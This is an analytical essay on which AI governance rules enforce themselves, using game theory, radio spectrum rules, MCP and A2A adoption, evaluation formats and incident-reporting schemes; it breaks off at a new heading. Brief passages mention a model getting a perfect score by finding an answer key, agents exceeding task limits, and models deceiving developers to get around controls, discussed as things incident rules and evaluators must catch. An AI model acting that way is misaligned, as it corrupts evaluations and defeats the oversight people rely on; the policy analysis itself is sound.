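# Self-enforcing rules in AI governance: where compliance pays, and whether it can support safety duties

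## What makes a rule self-enforcing, and how can one tell?

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, treaties and company promises meant to steer how firms and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules depend on an enforcer, such as a regulator that fines offenders or a court that orders them to stop. Between countries there is usually no enforcer, and a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it or leave. This is a serious problem for AI because the leading developers are based in rival states and also compete with one another within each state.

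A rule is self-enforcing if no party gains by breaking it alone while the others follow it, even if nobody punishes the breach. For example, people drive on the same side of the road as everyone else mainly because they would otherwise risk a head-on collision. The rules for international radio are a standard example. Several AI rules may at first seem to work the same way, including common formats for testing models, accident reports, labels that show where a picture came from, registers of AI systems and conditions on chip sales. Whether they do depends on what a rule-breaker loses, and how.

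### Two stations on one frequency

When two radio stations within range of each other broadcast on the same frequency, listeners can't hear either one clearly, and both stations lose their audience. The treaty term for this is harmful interference. *General Principles of International Telecommunications Law* (2023), a course reader, reprints the treaty wording, which includes anything that "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a service that keeps to the rules. Once the stations have moved to separate channels, neither has any reason to move back, even without an inspector, because a station that drifted onto its neighbour's channel would immediately ruin its own signal as well as the neighbour's.

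Two stations can sort this out by telephone, but thousands of stations in some 190 countries can't, so the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, keeps a Master International Frequency Register. Newcomers can use it to find out which channels are free. An entry that conforms to the treaty brings what the ITU calls a right to international recognition, which means that other governments have to take the station into account when they assign their own frequencies. A non-conforming entry is recorded for information only. Jakhu's *Dispute resolution under the ITU agreements* notes that the practice for satellites is "first-come, first-served", so a state that registers early has protection against latecomers. The comparison has limits, because a deliberate jammer wants the interference, and because governments also license stations and can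 fine or imprison offenders, as the ITU's *Spectrum management* sets out.

Game theorists call the stations' situation a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching or complementing the others' choices. Suppose stations A and B can each choose a clear channel or a slightly noisy one. A station alone on the clear channel gets 3 points, one alone on the noisy channel gets 2, and stations that share a channel get nothing. The first number in each cell is A's.

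| | B on the clear channel | B on the noisy channel |
|---|---|---|
| A on the clear channel | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A on the noisy channel | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

An outcome lasts if no player can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. If both stations are on the clear channel, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by moving to the noisy one, so that outcome doesn't last. If both are on the noisy channel, either could go from 0 to 3 by moving, so that doesn't last either. If A is on the clear channel and B is on the noisy one, moving would take A from 3 to 0 or B from 2 to 0, so neither moves. The reverse arrangement lasts for the same reason, so the game has two Nash equilibria.

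They are also stable in a stronger sense. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, borrowed the idea of a coordination equilibrium from the philosopher David Lewis. It is an outcome in which neither party can make *anyone* better off by changing its own behaviour. A station that leaves its slot harms both itself and its neighbour. This rules out free riding, which means benefiting from others' compliance without complying oneself.

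One can work out the value of a register from the same numbers. If two newcomers choose channels without knowing each other's choice, the only balanced pattern, where neither would do better by favouring one channel more, is for each to pick the clear channel three times in five. They then collide 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4) and average 1.2 points each, whereas under a settled plan even the station on the worse channel gets 2.

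A self-enforcing rule can still be a bad one, because people may have no reason to abandon it on their own. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes two farmers, Anil and Bala. Bala grows cassava because his father did, though his land is better suited to rice. Anil's best response is to grow rice, and once he does, Bala has no reason to switch. Both would be better off if they swapped crops, but neither can fix this alone. Similarly, a poor technical standard may persist because everyone already uses it, even when a better one exists.

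### Fighting over the rule, then obeying it

Both stations want a plan, but each wants the clear channel for itself, and they may argue about it for years. Suppose B loses the argument. It now gets 2 points if it stays on the noisy channel and 0 if it moves to A's, so it follows the plan out of self-interest, even if the negotiation was bitter.

In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991) argues that states setting rules for international communications agreed about what they wanted to avoid but disagreed about which workable arrangement to choose. Before the 1970s, the allocation of the radio spectrum caused little conflict. Then new technologies changed states' power and interests, and they began to fight over their shares. Relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. Krasner was criticizing scholars who treated international institutions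 as solutions to market failure. He thought they had overlooked how the gains were divided.

He also described areas where no common rules emerged. In broadcasting and in remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was lopsided, states disagreed about basic principles, and the stronger ones did as they pleased. A small change to the radio table produces the same result. Suppose A's transmitter is so powerful that B's signal hardly bothers it, so that sharing the clear channel gives A 3 and B 0. A now takes the clear channel whatever B does. A rule that gives A the clear channel will hold, but a rule that gives it to B won't, because A gains a point by breaking it. The original stations followed the rule because each could be hurt by the other's signal, and a party strong enough to ignore the interference lacks that reason to comply.

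Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at international cooperation begins with a dispute over terms, and that the longer the parties expect to live with the result, the more each can gain by holding out. In the radio table, a station facing a payoff of 2 can hold out for one round and get 0. If the other station then gives way, the holdout gets 3 a round instead of 2 and recovers its loss after two rounds. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already recognized this possibility but, according to Fearon, thought the general stability of coordination would usually outweigh it.

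*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the same reasoning to AI developers who want their future systems to be compatible enough to avoid ruinous conflicts with each other. If one developer is clearly ahead, the follower does best to go along with the leader's choice. In a close race, each may lock in its own choice before it can see the other's. If the developers release one version after another, each has some reason to hold out for its preferred arrangement. This is only a toy model, by the article's own account, but it correctly identifies late or failed agreement as a bigger danger than cheating afterwards.

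### When breaking the rule pays

Safety testing has a different structure, at least under the usual assumptions. Suppose two developers have each promised to fully test a new model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. Testing costs money and delays the release. If both test fully, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skimps, it reaches customers first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skimp, neither gains a lead and each gets 2, and the public is left with two poorly tested models.

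| | B tests fully | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skimps | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We can again check whether either developer would gain by changing its choice alone. If both test fully, either can go from 3 to 4 by skimping, so that outcome isn't stable. If only one skimps, the other can go from 1 to 2 by skimping too, so that isn't stable either. If both skimp, a developer that switched to full testing would drop from 2 to 1. Both skimping is therefore the only stable outcome, although both developers would prefer that both tested fully.

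This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, though all lose if all break it. Skimping earns a developer one extra point whether or not its rival tests, so it doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. In the radio game, a station's best choice depended entirely on where its neighbour was.

Parties to a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, which each side may leave alone because attacking the other side's satellites would invite an attack on its own. Suppose a developer values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's. Testing honestly forever is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), while skimping once and living with mutual skimping ever after is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The two are equal when *d* is one half, so a developer that values next year's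 payoff at more than half of this year's will keep its promise, provided the other developer would notice a breach and retaliate.

That proviso matters because retaliation also hurts the party that retaliates: each party gets 2 when both skimp on testing, compared with 3 when both test. After a breach, both sides would therefore be tempted to agree to start afresh. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) points out that full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three or more parties who can renegotiate, in contrast to more optimistic theorems about repeated games.

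Writers on cooperation nonetheless call arrangements of this sort "self-enforcing", which causes confusion. The economist Lester Telser called an agreement self-enforcing if the parties' later reactions would make cheating a net loss. Writers on treaties often mean that no member gains by leaving, once the remaining members' response is counted. In the model in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, for instance, the remaining members cut their own efforts when one leaves, which harms both the member that left and themselves. Stein rejected Telser's usage in a footnote. He considered a regime self-enforcing only if breaking it causes an immediate loss that doesn't depend on anyone's response.

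Stein uses "self-enforcing" in the strict sense, which matters for AI because a rival can't retaliate against skimped tests it never hears about. A radio station on the wrong channel, by contrast, suffers even if no one traces the signal.

These results depend on the numbers in the table, which people disagree about. Suppose the developers dread an accident so much that mutual full testing is worth 5 to each of them, with everything else as before. A developer that skimps while its rival tests fully now gets 4 instead of 5, so full testing by both is a lasting outcome. Skimping by both is one too, because a developer that tests alone gets 1 instead of 2. Which outcome occurs depends on how much each developer trusts the other to test. If *q* is the chance that the rival tests, testing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) and skimping is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so testing is better only when *q* is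 above one half.

So changing one pair of payoffs turns a promise the parties would break into one they can keep if they believe each other. Much of the argument over whether AI developers are in a "race" is about whether that entry is a 3 or a 5, and we have no way to measure it. Fearon complained that most of the work in such theories goes into arguing about what the parties prefer, and what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in a given case, before the game has explained anything. He also thought it wrong to sort issues into coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, since most agreements involve a bargain first and a temptation to cheat later. A very few, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves.

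### Joining an agreement and obeying it

Counting signatories is another way to misjudge whether a rule is self-enforcing. A state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, and it can withdraw with enough notice, so an agreement needs to give states a reason to belong as well as a reason to comply. Barrett observes that joining a treaty may resemble a coordination game while the duty inside it remains a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen when members restrict trade with outsiders. Once enough states have joined, every state wants to be a member, but each would still rather leave the burdensome part to the others.

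Suppose that large customers buy AI only from developers who belong to a testing pact. Every developer will join, and staying out becomes worse as more join. But membership doesn't change the payoffs from testing. A member that secretly skimps still gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get from honest testing, so every developer might belong to the pact and still do very little testing. To prevent this, the other members would have to make the benefits of membership conditional on testing, an arrangement known as linkage, and someone would have to check that each member had done the tests.

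Barrett thinks it is harder to keep parties in an agreement than to make them comply with it. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the others can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter that, smaller penalties will deter smaller lapses. But in his view, full membership does not mean the agreement has succeeded. When all the parties negotiate by consensus, they may settle on duties so light that everybody joins and complies, yet each still free rides by contributing too little.

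A good compliance record is ambiguous for the same reason. States mostly keep their treaties, perhaps because they care about their reputations, or perhaps because they sign only what they would have done anyway. In the second case, the agreement has little depth of cooperation, which is the difference between what parties do under it and what they would have done without it. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, following a survey by Hovi and colleagues, distinguishes three incentives that a demanding treaty has to supply: to ratify with a deep commitment, to remain in the treaty, and to comply. A large number of signatories is little evidence of the first incentive and no evidence of the other two.

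In radio, the gap between joining the ITU and obeying its rules is unusually small. A state outside the ITU would still suffer if its stations transmitted on its neighbours' frequencies, because interference does not depend on membership. It would miss the recognition that comes with an entry in the register, a benefit that other governments confer and could withhold.

### Five questions about the rule-breaker

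It helps to start with what happens to someone who breaks the rule, because it is hard to be sure which game people are playing.

1. **Does the breaker lose directly?** The loss has to come out of the breach itself, as interference does, which is Stein's condition. A fine doesn't count, and neither does a rival's revenge.
2. **Does it lose even if the breach stays secret?** A company that customers catch cheating may lose their business. That is a real loss, but it arrives only if someone finds out, and then the rule depends on inspectors, journalists or leaks.
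3. **Is the loss larger than the cost of complying?** A developer that released a badly tested model would suffer a little from its faults. If the tests cost ten times as much as the faults, it will skip the tests.
4. **Does this hold for the strongest and the most ill-intentioned party?** The average party is the wrong one to check. A giant may not feel the loss, and somebody who wants to do harm may welcome it.
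5. **Would it hold if no state punished anyone?** Where law and self-interest push the same way, good behaviour does not reveal which of them is doing the pushing.

A rule is self-enforcing for everybody if the answers to all five questions are yes, but few rules will meet that test. More often, the answers are yes for some parties and no for others. It is then useful to say for which parties the rule is self-enforcing and how much harm the others could do.

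Radio does well on the first three questions. A station that moves onto an occupied channel spoils its own signal, whether or not anyone knows who is transmitting. In the payoff table, B gets one point less on the noisy channel than it would with the clear channel to itself, but the clear channel was no longer free once A had settled there, and moving to it would lose B 2 points. The fourth answer is no, because a transmitter strong enough to drown out its neighbours can take any channel it likes, and a jammer wants to cause interference. The fifth answer is uncertain. Well-matched broadcasters who all want an audience would probably keep the channels in order without any penalties. Yet governments spend heavily on monitoring, which the ITU recommends for finding unauthorised stations as well as for tracing interference, and they would hardly do so if the physics of interference were enough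 to keep order. So even this model case of a self-enforcing rule holds by itself only among parties of roughly similar power who want to be heard.

A limit on training runs would bar developers from training any single model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the chips and data centres that AI systems need for training and running). A developer that exceeds the limit gets a more capable model, and nothing like interference offsets that gain, because the chips work as well above the limit as below it. If large models are dangerous, the developer endangers itself along with everyone else, and a developer convinced of the danger would stop without a rule. But one that thinks the danger is small, or its own precautions excellent, counts all of the profit and only its own share of the risk. The limit is meant for developers like this, and for them the answer to the first question is no.

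Secrecy makes things worse, because rivals who don't know about the breach stay under the limit and the breaker's lead lasts longer. On the third question, a developer that complies gives up the value of the model it never builds. For a leading firm that value could be enormous, and breaking the limit brings no direct loss to outweigh it. The strongest party has the hardware to exceed the limit by the most, and a party with bad intentions wants the capability that the limit is supposed to withhold. Small developers, whose chips could never have reached the limit, will comply without giving anything up, so a count of compliant firms would be high but misleading.

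If no state punished violations, the limit could still survive if every leading developer preferred mutual restraint to a lead, as in the version of the testing game where mutual caution is worth 5. Each would also have to think it more likely than not that the others were complying. A developer that can't see into its rivals' data centres has little basis for that belief, and a single capable rival that doesn't share the preference is enough to make the limit fail.

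## Do shared technical and evaluation formats spread without an enforcer?

AI's closest equivalent to a radio channel plan is a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages between programs. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have to search databases, read calendars and edit files, and the programs they use for this accept requests in different ways. Suppose ten AI applications each need to work with a hundred outside tools. If every pairing of application and tool needs its own connecting code, people have to write and maintain 1,000 connectors. If they all use one protocol, each application and tool needs only one connector, for a total of 110.

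### Connecting AI systems to tools and to each other

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give AI applications a standard way to use outside tools. A company that wants AI systems to use its tool provides a small program, called a server, that handles requests for it. An AI application can get a list of the server's tools, then send a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the search term "otters". The protocol fixes where each item goes in the message, so the application's developer doesn't have to write separate code for each tool.

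Anthropic's competitors quickly adopted its Model Context Protocol (MCP). On 26 March 2025 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, announced in a post that the company would support MCP across its products. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* treats that post as nearly the end of the contest between protocols. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP by December 2025, and there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. These companies adopted it because their customers wanted the connections it provided.

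Anthropic also counted over 97 million monthly downloads of the official Python and TypeScript development kits, which are ready-made code for building MCP connections. By 28 July 2026 the monthly figure was close to half a billion according to the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), and over 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The tracker in Gupta's *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which runs to November 2026, recorded about 656 million downloads in thirty days, nearly seven times the figure for the previous December. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program, but such a steep rise in under a year probably reflects a good deal of real use.

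In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. A neutral owner should reassure companies that don't want to depend on a competitor's plans, and the Agentic AI Foundation says the move allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to jointly build an extension that launched in January 2026. But OpenAI had adopted MCP more than eight months before the handover, so it evidently thought the connections were worth having even while a rival owned the protocol.

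Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers exchanges between agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, so that other agents can send it tasks. Google announced the protocol on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026). A year after the launch, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that the number of supporting organisations had tripled from about 50. In August 2026 A2A moved to the same foundation as MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that, by that foundation's own count, its membership had grown from fewer than 40 to more than 250 since December.

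An organisation can endorse a protocol without using it, so deployments are better evidence of adoption than lists of supporters. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes several. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, with the agents inside individual apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers through A2A. Huawei and Tencent are both Chinese companies, and they use a protocol that an American competitor designed. IBM merged its rival standard into A2A in August 2025.

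A developer that departs from one of these protocols loses connections at once. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, for example, a request sent over the web must carry the name of the tool in a particular place. If the name is somewhere else, equipment that relies on it can't route the request, and the tool doesn't work. Nobody has to catch the developer, and hiding the change wouldn't help. The loss grows as the protocol spreads, which economists call a network effect. When there were ten servers, a developer using a different format would have had to persuade ten owners to support it. Gupta found 64,935 servers in the official registry in November 2026.

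The protocols still need somebody to coordinate them. The July release of MCP removed the opening exchange that started each session, and developers who had built on it now have to rewrite their code. No developer could have made that improvement alone, for the same reason that neither Anil nor Bala could fix their crops alone. The maintainers could because everyone looks to them for the next version, even though they can't fine anyone who stays on the old one. They also promised that features they mark for removal will keep working for at least twelve months, so that nobody suddenly loses connections.

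A company with enough customers could still use its own format, and tool-makers would adopt it. The spread of MCP suggests only that the biggest AI companies of 2025 didn't think this was worth trying. People with bad intentions also have good reason to follow the protocol, since a malicious server that ignored it couldn't reach any victims.

The July release also contains a safety rule. When an application asks for access to a user's account, a login service sends it a code that it can exchange for access. The new rule requires the application to check which service issued the code, because an attacker could otherwise trick it into sending the code to the wrong place. Skipping this check saves the developer a little work and leaves users with most of the risk. The application still connects to everything, so its developer could ignore the rule for years without noticing any difference, whereas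 breaking the rule about tool names would make the product fail.

Putting the check in the development kit is a partial remedy. Developers who use the kit then comply without effort and would have to do extra work not to. The project also scores the kits on how closely they match the specification, and Model Context Protocol reports a perfect pass rate for the Ruby kit. A built-in check helps with developers who would skip it only because they are busy, but not with those who write their own code and prefer to leave it out.

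### What a score means without its settings

Formats for testing AI models are a harder case. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each try. A tester who allows one try per problem will report a score of about 30%, while one who allows five tries and counts any success will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵, if the tries are independent). Both scores are correct, but someone who sees only the numbers will think they describe very different models.

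An evaluation format is a fixed way of recording a test. The record states the task, the exact version of the model, and settings such as the number of tries and the time allowed. It also lists the tools available to the model, since a model with a web browser may look up an answer that another has to work out. It explains how the responses were scored, including whether a person or another AI system judged them. It also includes the raw logs, which are the full record of what the model received and did. A second tester can use the logs to score the same run again, or to discover that the model got a perfect score by finding the answer key.

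The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Each test has a set of problems, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer, and each run produces a log. Another institute can use the same files and change only the model. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) notes that AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also standardises the questions, which cover twelve categories of hazard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a voluntary programme in July 2026 in which it runs the tests itself. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, participants get common data, metrics and scoring, and NIST keeps the test data hidden so that no developer can train on it.

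A testing body has some reason of its own to use the common software, since it can then run tests that others have already written instead of rewriting them. But if it uses different software, the only drawback is the extra work. Its tests still run, and it can still publish the results, whereas an application with a home-made version of MCP fails to connect.

Governments have tried sharing tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has run three joint tests. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK has coordinated it since the name changed in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

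The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a "proof-of-concept". The institutes all tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They learned that small differences in method, and in how each institute ran the model, could change the results, even though their governments were friendly and wanted to agree.

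The second test measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the test's leaders. The institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The AI systems that graded the responses didn't always agree with human reviewers. A score for "safety in Telugu" therefore depends partly on whether an AI system or a person graded the responses, and a headline figure omits that detail.

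In its third test, in July 2025, the network turned to agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led the work on cybersecurity, and that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Because testing agents was so new, the organisers concentrated on problems of method and didn't try to rank the models. A year later, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice guidance document.

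The network took about twenty months to get from its first test to that guidance, and no member has to use it. Institutes also seem to lose little by staying out. They miss some useful lessons but carry on with their own work. The United States helped lead the first test, but neither the Australian account of the second nor the AI Security Institute's account of the third lists it as a participant.

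### One report or five

Developers have a stronger financial interest in a common format because they prepare the reports. If five authorities each wanted their own report on a new model, and each report cost 10 to prepare, the developer would pay 50. If the authorities instead agreed on one common report, also costing 10, and each added an annex on local matters costing 2, the developer would pay 20. The developer would save money even with two authorities, since two separate reports would cost 20 and a common one with two annexes would cost 14.

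Suppose one of the five authorities insists on its own report. The developer's bill rises from 20 to 28 (18 for a common report with four annexes, plus 10 for the separate report). The developer pays the extra 8, and the authority that caused it may not be affected at all. The comparison with radio fails here, because a station that leaves its channel spoils its own signal, while an authority that leaves the common format suffers only indirectly, for instance if developers release their models later in its country or if it has to pay for tests that others have already done.

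Christoph thinks these indirect costs are enough to make European requirements spread. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies its heaviest duties to models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers have to evaluate the model, document what they did and report serious incidents. They can prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also read. If the second is cheaper than a separate package for each country, Christoph argues, developers will choose it, and European practice will spread "through economics" whether or not other countries pass similar laws.

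Under Christoph's proposal, each report would contain a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether an evaluation met their own thresholds without commissioning another one. This would stop short of mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests as its own, but it would save much of the same work. Testers could also keep using different methods, since the format would standardize only how they described their results. Writing in February 2026, Christoph found that qualified evaluators were scarce and that the methods were changing faster than the standards.

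The argument is plausible, but it starts with an enforcer. Developers prepare the first report because the EU requires it, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce that requirement in August 2026. The use of that report elsewhere might spread without an enforcer, but if the EU stopped requiring the report, a developer could save the entire 20 by not preparing it. By contrast, no government ever told anyone to adopt MCP.

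Christoph writes that his reasoning applies best to countries that import AI, because countries that hope to build their own may prefer domestic testing rules, even expensive ones, as a way to develop local expertise. This exception, which he gives a single sentence, covers the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Those two governments can also most easily ignore a European form. The appeal of cheap paperwork is therefore strongest for the countries with the least control over how anyone builds advanced AI.

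### The flattering number

The saving of 30 is the same whatever the report contains. A developer that runs a thousand difficult tests, one that runs ten easy ones, and one that lies can all use the same template and save the same amount. A common format makes a weak test easier to recognise, because the reader can see what the tester did, but it gives nobody a reason to run a stronger one.

Changing a single setting, such as the harness, can change a model's score a lot. The harness is the software that gives a model its task, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. Suppose a developer's new model takes a test of unfamiliar puzzles. It scores 60% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and 95% with a harness that uses memory features the developer designed for its own model.

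The developer will want to advertise the 95%, and that may be reasonable, because the higher figure is probably closer to what customers will get if they can use the memory features too. But anyone comparing the model with a competitor's needs the 60%, since otherwise they would be comparing one company's harness with another's. Reporting either score without naming the harness would mislead some readers.

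A developer might name the harness voluntarily if readers assumed that every unexplained score came from the most flattering setup. A developer with a good score on the standard harness would then want to say so, and readers would suspect that developers who said nothing had no such score. Most readers of product announcements aren't that suspicious. An independent organisation could run both tests and publish the scores side by side, but somebody would have to pay it and give it access to the model.

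Developers may instead want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities. If the same two scores measured skill at breaking into computer systems, and a score above 80% obliged the developer to restrict access to the model, the developer would prefer the standard harness and its 60%. It could fill in every field of the form truthfully and still offer unrestricted access to a model with abilities that the better harness would have revealed. To prevent this, the rules would have to specify the harness or require the tester to look for the strongest one. Either requirement would burden developers, and a common format doesn't make anyone want to accept that burden.

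The format can't ensure that the tester is honest either. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, whose pay doesn't depend on what they find, and who can be open about their methods and access. These conditions concern the relationship between the tester and the company, which could be bad even if the form is completed perfectly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that even an excellent test may reveal little beyond its own settings. Good records of those settings help readers see this problem but don't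 solve it.

### A Chinese-led standard in Europe

Even rivals should be able to share a format if adopting it takes little effort and commits them to little. In November 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported an apparent example. It said the European Union had adopted an international standard on AI data quality, developed under China's leadership, and would use it to check compliance with European requirements. The newspaper's source was a press conference by China's market regulator. An article on a Chinese technology site, ITHome's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, attributed the adoption more vaguely to "relevant European bodies" and identified the standard as ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024. Chinese state media also covered the press conference, but Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* did not mention the European adoption.

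The adoption did happen, but it was eighteen months old by then, and the standards organisation CEN made it, not the European Union. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), records that CEN approved the text unchanged on 18 May 2025. CEN and its sister body CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. Their rules oblige those bodies to make the text a national standard and to withdraw any that conflict with it, but they don't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC standard lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it, so an Estonian company can buy a copy for €24.80 without having to comply.

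The standard describes how an organisation of any size or in any business should plan, check and improve the quality of the data it uses to train and test AI systems. It does not prescribe particular tools or platforms. A company that sells in both China and Europe benefits from having one procedure for both, and neither government gives anything up. This is a real case of rivals sharing a technical rule, but the rule is undemanding because careful companies already do much of what it describes.

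Europe is writing a separate standard for the legally binding data requirements in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who leads the European working group on data, describes a draft that follows that article. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed the draft as under development in July 2026. The first standard Europe wrote to support the Act, which covers companies' quality management, is also a European text, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). So Europe adopted the international standard unchanged where compliance was optional, but is writing its own standards where a company's right to sell a high-risk system may depend on the wording.

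## Would AI developers report incidents if nobody made them?

An accident at one AI company can show the others what to avoid, but reporting it exposes the company's own mistake and mostly benefits its competitors. Deciding whether to report is therefore harder than deciding which form to use. A common form saves work on incident reports, just as it does on test reports, so companies that do report have a reason to adopt one.

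### What the forms ask for

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a form for reporting AI incidents that any country can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the form's 29 questions, drawn from 88 in four existing systems, including a database of AI accidents and a portal for product recalls. The seven compulsory questions cover the incident's title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

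The form's fields for the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that built it are all optional. This makes sense because anybody can fill in the form, and a patient who gets bad advice from a hospital's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on. But a developer could also file a valid report without saying which of its models failed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission published a standard template in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The EU's Code of Practice also lists what a report should contain, and it covers causes in more depth than the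 OECD's compulsory questions. The developer has to identify the model, describe the chain of events and explain which safeguards failed.

American agencies took a different approach. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without being told to. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" because, ExecutiveGov reports, an executive order requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An action can count even if it hurts nobody. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders as examples.

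Seven of the ten practices apply within the developer's own organization. The developer should restrict what agents can reach, prepare its staff, monitor the agents, protect the monitors from them, preserve evidence, shut down agents that misbehave, and check that its controls work before restarting. The other three concern reporting to anyone whose systems an agent compromised, to the government, and, where appropriate, to the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the request to share information with NIST and the NSA also covers near misses.

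California and New York have passed binding rules on reporting incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting but hasn't taken effect yet.

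| Scheme | What calls for a report | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD form | Harm, or an event that could plausibly have caused it | None | No |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code | Yes, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| US federal practices | Control incident or near miss | None fixed | No |
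| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU amended its timetable in July 2026, so older accounts of these duties can be out of date. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments did not change the reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for these high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the postponed parts of the Act, and Article 73 isn't among them. Article 73 may therefore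 already formally apply, but it binds hardly anyone because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet.

### The reward for keeping quiet

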